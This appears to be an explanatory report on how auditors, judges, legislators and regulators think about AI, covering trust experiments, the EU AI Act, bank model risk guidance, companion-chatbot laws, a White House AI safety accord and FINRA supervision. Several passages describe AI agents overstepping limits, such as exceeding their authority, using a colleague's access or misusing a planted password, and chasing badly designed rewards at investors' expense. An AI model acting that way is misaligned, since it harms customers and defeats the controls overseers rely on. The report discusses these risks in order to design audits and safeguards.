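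Commerford and Holman found that detail removed a prejudice about the source, but they did not test a version in which the specialist's evidence was bad. Their result therefore doesn't show that detail made the managers better at telling good AI evidence from bad. Since a wrong number can also come with a plausible explanation, the result isn't enough for a firm to conclude that its AI should always explain itself.

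In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) had auditors compare a client's valuation of a patent with an estimate from their own firm's algorithm. They told some auditors that the algorithm could learn from new information and others that it was static. They also varied the economic background, so that a key input to the valuation was either fairly predictable or very uncertain.

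When uncertainty was high, auditors relied more on the learning algorithm than on the static one and proposed larger adjustments. Higher uncertainty reduced their reliance on the static algorithm but did not detectably reduce their reliance on the learning one. A second experiment produced the same pattern with people, not necessarily managers, who played accounting managers and revised their own estimates after seeing the algorithm's. According to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), the researchers recruited them online and required an undergraduate degree in business.

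Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that participants used a mental model. The auditors inferred from one fact about the system how well it would cope with changing conditions, and they acted on that inference mainly when conditions were changing. If the word "learning" had simply impressed them, it should have mattered about as much when the input was predictable.

The mental model leaves out how easily an algorithm can be documented and tested, though. An adaptive algorithm may handle an economic shock better, but last quarter's test of it may no longer apply. A static algorithm is easier to document and retest. The participants had little reason to consider this, because they had to propose an adjustment or an estimate, not decide how to test the system next year.

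### Partners, prestige and professional pride

Two further experiments suggest that auditors' responses to AI sometimes have little to do with what they think AI is. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes the first, in which 84 external auditors judged whether a client had overvalued one of its business units. The client saw no need for a write-down, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in its assumptions.

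The auditors read that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been either too skeptical or not skeptical enough. They also read that their data analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner wanted less skepticism, only the auditors who read that their tool was more sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence supporting the client. When the partner wanted more skepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

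Calling the tool "sophisticated" affected auditors only when the partner wanted a gentler audit. If the word had only changed what they thought the tool could do, it should have had an effect whatever the partner wanted. The researchers think an impressive tool led auditors to expect a better evaluation from the partner if they reached the conclusion the client preferred. If so, the auditors were mainly responding to incentives and using the tool to justify their choice. One of the researchers recruited the participants through professional contacts, and a data analytics tool need not involve AI, so the result may not apply to every audit firm or AI agent. Even so, a firm that uses a vendor's promotional language to introduce an agent to its auditors should expect some of them to use the agent as an excuse for a gentler audit.

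The second experiment was about professional pride. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What’s Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, asked highly experienced auditors to rank their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skill and others about the importance of their weakest. The auditors then did a seemingly unrelated task, in which a client had used an aggressive discount rate to value an asset. In every case a valuation specialist pointed this out, and the researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

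Auditors who had just written about their weakest skill gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and they rated the specialist as less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill did not discount the AI-based advice. Moone (2026), in *Study*, reports that the researchers worked with several large audit firms in the Netherlands and repeated the experiment with a neutral group, who wrote about what they saw on their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this neutral group did.

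The auditors learned nothing about AI by writing about their own skills, so the exercise probably didn't change what they thought AI could do. Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors discount AI's advice to protect themselves when they feel that the profession no longer values what they are good at. A more charitable explanation for part of the result is that an auditor who has just written about being weak in data analytics may reasonably be careful with advice that is hard to check without that skill. But this doesn't explain why writing about an unrelated strength should increase reliance compared with writing about a commute.

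The specialist was a person in every version, but the auditors thought less of the specialist for using AI. Algorithm aversion can therefore extend to colleagues who use AI, and a specialist who expects this has a reason not to mention using it. An audit firm that needs to know which evidence came from a model would then be less likely to find out.

In this experiment, as in the one about the bank, rejecting the specialist's advice meant accepting the client's aggressive figure, so the auditors who distrusted AI were not more skeptical overall. An auditor's suspicion of AI is therefore not necessarily a safeguard.

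### A photograph, a name and a tone of voice

Unlike these experiments, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) gave the AI a face or a personality, but its participants were 1,256 members of the public, nearly all in the US, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each asked a chatbot how to invest some savings. The chatbot had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly or machine-like way of writing. The researchers tested all eight combinations.

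The chatbot's writing style did the most to make it seem human, raising its average rating by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo added 0.20 points. The name added less than 0.01, which is some evidence against blaming careless reviews on an agent's human name. None of the combinations had a detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot.

People who found the chatbot more human-like did trust it more, whichever version they had seen. This is only a correlation, and people who tend to trust machines may also tend to see them as human. The link with perceived risk depended on how much people said they knew about finance. Among those who claimed little knowledge, seeing the chatbot as human-like went with more trust in its competence, which went with seeing the investment as less risky. Among those who claimed a lot of knowledge, this path was weaker, and there was a stronger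 direct link in the opposite direction, with people seeing the recommended investment as riskier when the chatbot seemed more human. All these links were small.

If auditors resemble the second group, a warm tone might make them more cautious about a recommendation. But the participants rated their own knowledge, and knowing about investments is different from having a duty to check someone's work. The experiment is better evidence about the customers compliance officers have to protect. If a bank gives its investment chatbot a warm tone, the customers it reassures may be those who know least about finance.

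### Pakistani judges learn to use a chatbot

In the largest recent experiment on a legal profession, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to give trial judges a chatbot called JudgeGPT. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and could search about 129,000 court rulings and statutes. The 1,559 participants made up about half of the country's trial judges, and only a quarter of them were familiar with language models beforehand.

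The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the chatbot and a course on how to use it. The course covered how language models work, showed good and bad answers, and had judges practice checking citations against the sources. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

Judges in the first group submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 in the second. Access also raised judges' support for using such assistants in their work by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. Support was already high among judges without the chatbot, at about 3.5, so there is little sign of algorithm aversion. However, these judges had enrolled in a course on technology, and they were considering an assistant for their own use rather than evidence that contradicted a party before them.

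The targeted course also seems to have led judges to use the chatbot more to summarize and improve text and less for open-ended legal questions, where an invented answer is harder to catch. This experiment comes closer than the others to teaching professionals a better mental model and observing how they use it. But these judges also used the chatbot about eight times as much, so they may have learned some of its limits from experience.

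Judges in the trial still delegated some of their judgment to the chatbot. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that roughly a fifth of the prompts asked for the best decision, or for legal reasoning or opinions with little input from the judge. Training lowered the share of inappropriate requests. The Supreme Court of Pakistan had already told judges to verify the chatbot's references.

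Court records suggest that the chatbot did not harm the judges' work. In a district where about 20% of judges had taken the targeted course, courts resolved about 6% more cases than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and the rate of appeals fell very slightly. These figures compare districts, not individual judges, and cover only one year, so higher courts had not yet had time to reverse many of the decisions. A low appeal rate is also a poor measure of how well judges checked citations, because a litigant has to notice a bad citation before appealing over it. An auditor would want to plant false citations and count how many the judges caught.

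### What legislators clicked on

Lawmakers are harder to test than judges because researchers can't easily assign them different versions of a bill. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe an email experiment in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators.

Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A third group gave only background on the think tank. The emails also emphasized either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked the links, registered for a webinar about AI, or attended it.

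*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, compared with the background email. The two were about equally effective. Legislators engaged as much with the ethical emails as with the economic ones, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in well-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

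The experiment measures how AI gets onto a lawmaker's agenda, a much earlier stage than choosing who must test a system or who pays when it fails. Opening an email, answering it or clicking on a link shows only that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was interested enough to look. A legislator could click on the story about Robert Williams and still vote against limits on facial recognition.

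Lawmakers' attention to these emails also depends on details unrelated to AI. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes similar trials with emails about substance use. Stories about the sender's own experience or motives led to more clicks, but stories about someone else did not, and sometimes reduced engagement. The story of Robert Williams was also about someone other than the sender.

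Schiff and Schiff's results suggest that legislators in 2021 had not settled on one way of looking at AI. A lawmaker who is willing to read about either exports or wrongful arrests is still open to more than one idea of what the law should address. Schiff and Schiff did not compare AI to a tool, an employee or a child, so their results don't show how those comparisons affect lawmakers.

### Why people distrust AI advice but miss errors in its work

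The auditors in these experiments gave AI too little weight, while the managers who reviewed drafts labeled as AI work missed most of the planted errors. Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict between these results, though people may also be inconsistent about AI.

The auditors had to decide how much weight to give each of two conflicting estimates, while the managers had to find the errors in a single document. A reviewer can be suspicious of AI in general and still miss a wrong figure, because general suspicion doesn't help locate specific errors. The managers also missed many errors in drafts they thought a person had written.

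The easier choice also differed for auditors and managers. Auditors could avoid confronting a client who was confident in its own figures by discounting the AI's evidence, while managers could avoid extra work by accepting a draft and signing it. Both groups leaned toward the choice that caused them less trouble. That tendency would explain the results without assuming that auditors and managers have different mental models of AI, but no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

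The experiments also differed in the quality of the AI's output, so it's impossible to say who trusted AI correctly. In the auditor experiments, the AI gave useful evidence against a questionable estimate, so relying on it more counted as the better response, while in the managers' experiment the drafts contained errors, so relying on them less was better. A fair test would give the same auditors AI evidence that varies in whether it is correct and whether it supports the client. That would show whether they follow the evidence or do whatever is easier.

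In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose to test whether handing work to generative AI makes auditors less motivated and worsens their judgment on the next task. If it does, an auditor who distrusts AI could still check less carefully after using it.

The same manager can make both kinds of mistake. Suppose the invoice agent recommends holding a payment while the supplier is on the phone asking for the money. The manager may decide that the agent is being fussy and release the payment. An hour later, the agent recommends approving another invoice, and the manager signs without checking the discount line. Telling this manager to trust AI more would make the second mistake more likely, and telling them to trust it less would make the first more likely. Requiring a written reason for overriding a hold would make the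 first mistake less likely, and the usual sample checks could catch the second.

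## Rules that treat AI as a product, a model or a tool

Rules often tell auditors and compliance officers what to test, record and report, so their choice of controls doesn't depend only on their own view of AI. A rule's wording shows who has the duties, what triggers them and what counts as evidence that a firm has met them. The wording is much weaker evidence of what the rule's drafters believed about AI.

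In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework called *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers ordinary work such as fraud detection and customer service, and agency staff can use the term without believing that the software is smarter than people. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) explains that the term refers to the technologies US law previously called artificial intelligence, and cites an executive order. In another, it discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human then reviewed, edited and approved it.

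Legal powers and political bargaining also affect how laws describe AI. The EU adopted its AI Act mainly under a treaty article that lets it harmonize national rules for the internal market, and it has decades of product safety law written on that basis. Drafters with this power will tend to write about products, whatever they think AI is. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the large models behind chatbots, so the final text reflects what those governments would accept as well as how people understood the models.

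### Two pictures of AI in one EU law

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), Claire Boine argues that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts one picture of AI on top of another. When the European Commission started work on its 2020 white paper, officials mostly thought of AI as software for recognizing faces, targeting advertisements and making decisions about people. They had also read about several scandals. Amazon's experimental hiring tool had learned to mark down résumés containing words like "women's". COMPAS, which US courts use to predict reoffending, had labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white ones. The Dutch tax authority's software had wrongly flagged thousands of families, most of them with dual nationality, for childcare benefit fraud.

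The law that followed is mainly a product safety law. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and lists others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, access to education, policing and decisions on asylum. A company that sells a system for a listed use must manage its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and a way for people to oversee it. The company then assesses whether the system meets these requirements, usually without an outside assessor, and puts the CE mark on it, as a toy maker does. The organization that uses the system must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

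Boine describes the list of high-risk uses as a catalogue of the scandals. That is true of much of the list, but scandals about bias don't explain why it also includes safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, or why another part of the Act covers AI in products such as elevators and medical devices. One would expect officials to include these if they were extending existing product law to a new component. Boine's account therefore explains why the Act covers so many decisions about people better than it explains why the Act takes the form of product law.

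The second picture came with ChatGPT, which had no single purpose and so didn't fit a law organized by use. According to Boine, legislators had little time and little evidence of harm from such systems, and turned to researchers who worried that AI as capable as humans could cause a catastrophe. Many of these researchers relied on scaling laws, which OpenAI researchers had described in 2020. Under these laws, a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computation used to train it. With an exponent of about 0.05, ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89).

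Researchers reasoned that models trained with more computation are more capable and therefore riskier. Under the final EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must assess that risk, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

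A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Such a test is useful because a lawyer can apply it before anyone agrees on how to measure danger. But the scaling law describes errors in predicting text, and inferring risk from it is a judgment.

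ChatGPT made general-purpose AI an urgent issue for EU legislators, but some member states' governments had already seen the gap. Governments were discussing general-purpose AI in 2021 and included it in the position they adopted in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. Boine describes legislators whom ChatGPT caught unprepared while the three EU institutions were already negotiating the final text, but those negotiations began in June 2023, months after ChatGPT's release.

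The Act also uses more than the computation threshold to decide which models pose systemic risk. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, taking into account its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. These criteria fit an AI agent much better than a count of operations does.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal kept the product-safety structure.

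### What falls between the two pictures

Boine's main example of a gap is the companion chatbot, which simulates a friend or romantic partner. She cites a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a persona on the app Character.AI. Companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list, and Boine writes that the models behind them fall far below 10^25 operations and may not even reach 10^23, the level at which the Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose.

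That last point is doubtful for newer models. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^22 operations, just under the lower line. But developers now train models of that size on far more text, and 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the line. Crossing it makes little difference to a lonely teenager, because it mainly brings duties on documentation and copyright, which fall on whoever trained the model. A company that only adjusts someone else's model to sound affectionate may have none of these duties.

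Two other parts of the Act do apply to companions. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulating people, or exploiting their age or disability, in ways that distort their behavior and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could use that ban against an app that exploits lonely children, but it would have to prove the distortion and the actual or likely harm. The maker of a hiring tool, by contrast, must produce evidence that the tool is safe before selling it. So Boine is right that companions may escape the strictest scrutiny.

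An agent that processes suppliers' invoices isn't on the high-risk list either, so the firm using it would have few duties under the Act. That may be reasonable, since a wrong payment is usually easier to reverse than a wrongful arrest. The firm could still borrow the Act's rule that the maker of a high-risk system must assess it again after a substantial modification, unless the maker planned and assessed the change in advance. The firm could apply this rule when a vendor replaces the model behind an agent with a good record.

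The Act's product rules are weaker against an agent that acts outside its intended purpose, because the provider specifies that purpose and much of the testing is based on it. A tester can check whether a hiring tool ranks candidates fairly because ranking candidates is all it does. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may cause harm through a step that nobody thought to include in the specification, such as sending a message to a supplier.

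### How a bank checks a model

Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans and estimate losses, and they manage "model risk", the risk that a model is wrong or misused. From 2011 the main US guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC developed jointly. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it but kept the main steps.

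Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how many small businesses will default on their loans within a year. The bank first records the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. How thoroughly it then checks the model depends on how much money is at stake and what it uses the estimate for.

Validators then review the model, generally before anyone relies on it. They check whether the design, assumptions and data make sense, and might object if all the data came from years of low interest rates. They also compare the model's estimates with what happened. If the model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and there were 310, the bank would consider adjusting or rebuilding it. After launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model, because a change in the economy or in the kind of customers the bank serves can make a good model worse.

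All of this depends on what the guidance calls "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. This is much stricter than requiring a second signature, because an analyst who finds the flaw in the default model doesn't provide effective challenge if the head of lending can ignore the finding.

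SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". It acknowledged that models could be complicated and wrong, but its guidance works best when a model produces a number for a known purpose and somebody can later compare that number with reality. This description fits the invoice agent's confidence in a match, but not its memo or its email to a supplier.

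The 2026 revision narrows the definition of a model to "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the old guidance applied to all banks. Under the new guidance, examiners won't criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

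A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", while other kinds of AI remain covered. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework. The footnote also tells banks to use their existing risk management to decide on controls for whatever the guidance leaves out, which suggests that the exclusion did not mean regulators had no objection to whatever banks did with agents.

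By July, bank examiners were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). In its April notice to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The agencies had not yet made that request on July 9, when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared.

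Banks had reason to want an answer sooner. In a report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC wrote that banks may consider expanding their use of both kinds of AI for "material financial decisions". The OCC also warned in the report that these systems are hard to explain and that methods for validating them are still evolving.

Treating AI as a model is particularly useful for finding shared weaknesses. Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes assessing the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. A bank that applied this to its agents might discover from its inventory that the agent drafting payment memos and the one checking them run on the same vendor's model, which an organization chart showing them as two colleagues would not reveal.

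The model view misses cases where an accurate system does something it shouldn't. For example, an invoice agent might match every purchase order correctly but use a colleague's access to look up a missing document.

### Ranking agents by what they can do

The OCC's November framework for examiners deals with much of this. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Banks will still read it closely because it indicates what examiners may ask.

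Under the framework, a bank may classify an AI system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. The April guidance would probably exclude the simple agent because it is rule-based software, regardless of how much money it could move.

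The OCC's test is also nearly the reverse of the EU's computation threshold. A small model with permission to release payments would rank low by the computation used to train it and high by its possible consequences. The tests have different purposes because the EU's applies to developers, who can't know every use of their models, while the OCC's applies to banks, which should know how they use theirs. The OCC's test is much more useful to a compliance officer.

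Before deploying an AI agent, a bank may write down what the agent is and is not for, who or what can start it, which data it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Some of this resembles a job description, and rules for brokerages and law firms take that comparison further.

Examiners also distinguish two kinds of human involvement. A "human in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect, as the manager does when signing off on an invoice. A "human on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in, so someone who can see the payment queue but can't freeze it doesn't qualify.

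Morrison Foerster reports that banks may adapt model risk management to systems that change often, depend on outside vendors or don't give the same answer every time. A system whose answers vary has to be tested repeatedly. Suppose an AI agent misreads a certain invoice layout one time in 20. A validator used to a loan model that always gives the same estimate for the same borrower might well run only one test, which would miss the problem 95% of the time. If the runs are independent, 20 of them have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of revealing it, and it takes about 60 to reach 95%.

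Under the framework, AI still counts as an addition to a bank's existing risks, and examiners are not to treat it as a separate category. This keeps the credit department responsible for bad loans even when an AI agent recommended them. However, a bank that files each agent failure under credit, compliance or operations could miss that the same agent caused failures in all three.

### Personality as a design feature

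Lawmakers in California, New York and China have recently regulated chatbots that behave like friends or partners. These laws treat a chatbot's personality as something a company designs and can therefore change, without settling whether the chatbot really has one.

California's law, passed in 2025, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. New York's, in force since November 2025, is more specific. It describes systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, all of which a tester can check for. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft on services that imitate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles to interact emotionally with users. Bye and Kuhlmann report that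 the measures China adopted in 2026 prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence.

| Subject | California | New York | China (December 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is AI | When a reasonable person could be misled, and always for users known to be minors | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and every three hours in long ones | Clear notice that the user is interacting with AI |
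| Breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors | No separate duty | Reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| Suicide and self-harm | Published protocol, including referral to crisis services | Protocol for detecting warning signs and referring users to crisis services | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Other protection for minors | Measures against sexually explicit content | No separate duty | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship |

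In California, people injured by a violation can sue, and starting in July 2027, companies must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

The crisis protocols are the best example of where the product view works. A company can test its protocol before release, as it would test a smoke alarm. Testers can send the chatbot differently worded messages that suggest a user is in danger and check whether the referral appears. They should repeat the test late in a long conversation, since a chatbot that responds properly to a first message may not do so after weeks of role play.

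The value of the reminders is more doubtful. They correct the belief that the chatbot is human, but Bye and Kuhlmann point out that people who form close relationships with AI often know that it isn't. A teenager can read "this is not a person" every three hours and remain just as attached. The attachment that builds up over months may also be harmful even when each message is harmless, and a test of single answers will miss that kind of failure.

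China's ban on engineering dependence addresses the harm more directly than a reminder does, but it is harder to apply. An inspector can look for a reminder on the screen, while showing that a company engineered dependence requires evidence about its intentions, its design choices or the effects on users. The Chinese draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, so a rule meant to protect lonely people would make companies monitor them more closely.

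Bye and Kuhlmann object to these laws, too, for overruling users' perceptions. They distinguish warning people about a product from telling them how to interpret their own experience. The objection applies much more to the Chinese draft than to New York's law. A notice that a chatbot isn't human is a statement about the product, and users are still free to value the chatbot.

They also compare the issue to addictive medicines, where doctors screen individual patients instead of presuming every patient is at risk. This comparison is awkward for their position because screening chatbot users one by one would require the kind of emotional assessment in the Chinese draft, while a general notice requires no judgment about anyone.

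Their account does identify a harm that product law handles badly. Withdrawing a product is normally the safe choice, but users may grieve when they lose a companion. After China's measures, major platforms removed companion functions, which cut millions of users off from their accumulated conversations. OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused a considerable backlash. A regulator that orders a companion off the market could at least require notice and a way for users to keep their conversations.

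These laws have little to do with most AI at work. California exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations, so the invoice agent would be exempt however friendly its memos were. The experiment with the investment chatbot gives no strong reason to change this exemption, since the friendly style did not detectably raise trust.

### Auditing the model or auditing the company

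At the end of September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced several.

By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. But the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

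Under the published wording, the outside auditor examines the AI system rather than the company. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as stating that the team and the auditor are "to monitor model safety". A board committee, made up of the company's own directors, will review the company's "compliance with the Accord". In a financial audit, by contrast, the outside auditor examines the company's accounts and, at larger listed companies, its controls over them.

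The companies also agreed to set up controls meant to keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor would check this differently depending on whether the audit covered the model, the control or the company. To audit the model, an auditor would put it in a test environment, leave a password where the model can find it and see whether the model uses it. To audit the control, an auditor would stage an unauthorized login and see whether the company's monitoring raises an alarm. To audit the company, an auditor would look through past alarms to find out who read them, how that person responded and whether anyone released a model despite a warning.

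The first two audits suit the product view, and access control is probably that view's strongest point here. Giving a model no valid credentials for a system is safer than giving it credentials and trusting its statement that it won't use them. But an audit of the model would miss bad decisions by people who had good information. A company could pass every test the auditor runs and still ignore the next warning, or give a more capable version wider internal access than the audited version had.

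"Monitor" is also an odd word for an auditor's job. A company normally monitors its own controls to keep them working, and an auditor then checks whether it does so. An outside firm that watches the models every day becomes part of the control, so it can't give an independent opinion on whether that control works, just as an accountant can't independently audit books he keeps himself.

The order of the deadlines is also a problem. Auditors compare what they find with agreed criteria, but the companies are due to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place. An auditor will later be judging its own work if it helps to write those standards, and may have to start without knowing what counts as a pass if it doesn't.

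Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in how strict the requirements are. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (2026), she describes a "giant loophole" in the accord. The article raises the question of who audits the AI auditors. The PCAOB inspects the work of auditors of US listed companies and can sanction those auditors. The commitments announced in December name no equivalent for AI.

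The companies' contracts with their auditors could fix some of this. A contract can specify which versions of a model the auditor may test, including those used only inside the company, and whether the auditor may review past alarms and the decisions that followed. The contract can also have the auditor report to the board committee rather than to the safety team it is checking.

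## Rules that treat AI like supervised staff

Rules that long predate AI require US brokerages and law firms to supervise the people who work for them. These firms now have to work out how the rules apply when an AI agent does part of the work. Some controls for staff work equally well on software, but others depend on things only people have, such as a career they could lose.

### What FINRA has told brokerages

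The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerages, wrote its main supervision rule with people in mind. The rule, *3110. Supervision*, requires a firm to supervise the activities of each "associated person", assign every registered person to a supervisor and discuss compliance with its registered staff at least once a year.

But the rule covers the firm's business as well as its people. A registered principal (a manager qualified to supervise) must review all transactions in the firm's securities business, with a written record of the review. If an AI agent enters an order, the firm needs that review whether or not anyone thinks of the agent as an employee.

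FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in December 2025. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reminds firms that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool". It warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, that multi-step work can be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to pursue results that hurt investors. It says firms may want to consider how to monitor an agent's access, track its actions and restrict what it can do, and where to involve a person.

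For generative AI in general, FINRA also suggests that firms store prompts and outputs. It suggests keeping a record of which model version they used and when, which has no equivalent in personnel files.

In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive who spent 17 years at the FBI, compared AI agents with staff in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He begins with the human meaning of "agent", then explains that AI agents are clearly not people. Unlike human employees, he writes, they lack tacit knowledge, and they may also lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on.

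Tacit knowledge is what people know but nobody has written down. A broker's assistant will probably worry if an 85-year-old client suddenly wants to sell everything and wire the money to a new account, even if no procedure mentions it. Ruppert offers no evidence that AI agents would miss this, and a model trained on millions of documents about fraud might well notice. An agent is more likely to lack local knowledge, such as the fact that this client always phones before moving money. A firm can find out what an agent misses by giving it cases that the firm's written procedures don't cover.

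Ruppert also lists the types of agents brokerages are exploring. Some would execute trades, and others would watch for insider trading and other prohibited practices, which is partly a supervisor's job. FINRA expects firms to make reasonable efforts to check that human supervisors are qualified by experience or training. When a firm relies on generative AI in its supervisory system, however, FINRA suggests that the firm's procedures consider the "integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model", which are much the same qualities a bank examiner would ask about in a model that predicts loan defaults.

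FINRA's newest suggestions for AI agents are stricter than the rules most brokers work under. FINRA published them in its 2027 oversight report on December 7, 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The suggested safeguards for agents include narrow access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. Most firms need their brokers to place trades, but the last safeguard would keep agents from doing so. It also leaves little room for the trade execution agents that Ruppert described 11 months earlier.

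### Does FINRA want agents treated as employees?

FastTrackr sells software that automates the paperwork when financial advisers move between firms. Its post *AI and Compliance* tells compliance officers that, in FINRA's view, firms must treat agentic AI systems "as if they were employees". In the same post, FastTrackr calls the AI a tool and concedes that FINRA hasn't issued detailed guidance. The post opens with a summary marked "For AI Citation", so FastTrackr presumably hopes chatbots will repeat it. A compliance officer who asks a chatbot what FINRA requires may then get a vendor's interpretation.

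FINRA's own statements don't support the claim. Its 2026 report groups generative AI with other technology and tools, Ruppert contrasts agents with human employees, and his post includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. FastTrackr has turned a list of things to consider into requirements. *FINRA compliant AI*, from another vendor, Cognetryx, comes closer. It states that existing rules apply to AI-assisted work just as they do to work by humans. This follows from FINRA's neutrality about technology and doesn't make the AI a member of staff.

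Most of the controls that FastTrackr recommends are sensible however the AI is described. A firm defines what the system may do, a person approves important documents before they go out, and the system logs each step. In one example, the software drafts a letter to a client in California, and the compliance department must approve it before it goes out. FastTrackr sells these features, so it has an interest in presenting them as what the regulator wants.

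The employee comparison could still do harm if a firm took it literally. Managers usually supervise employees less closely after a few good years, but an AI agent with a good record may be running on a new model that its record doesn't cover. A firm that relied on its staff procedures might also neglect the steps FINRA suggests for software, such as testing and recording model versions.

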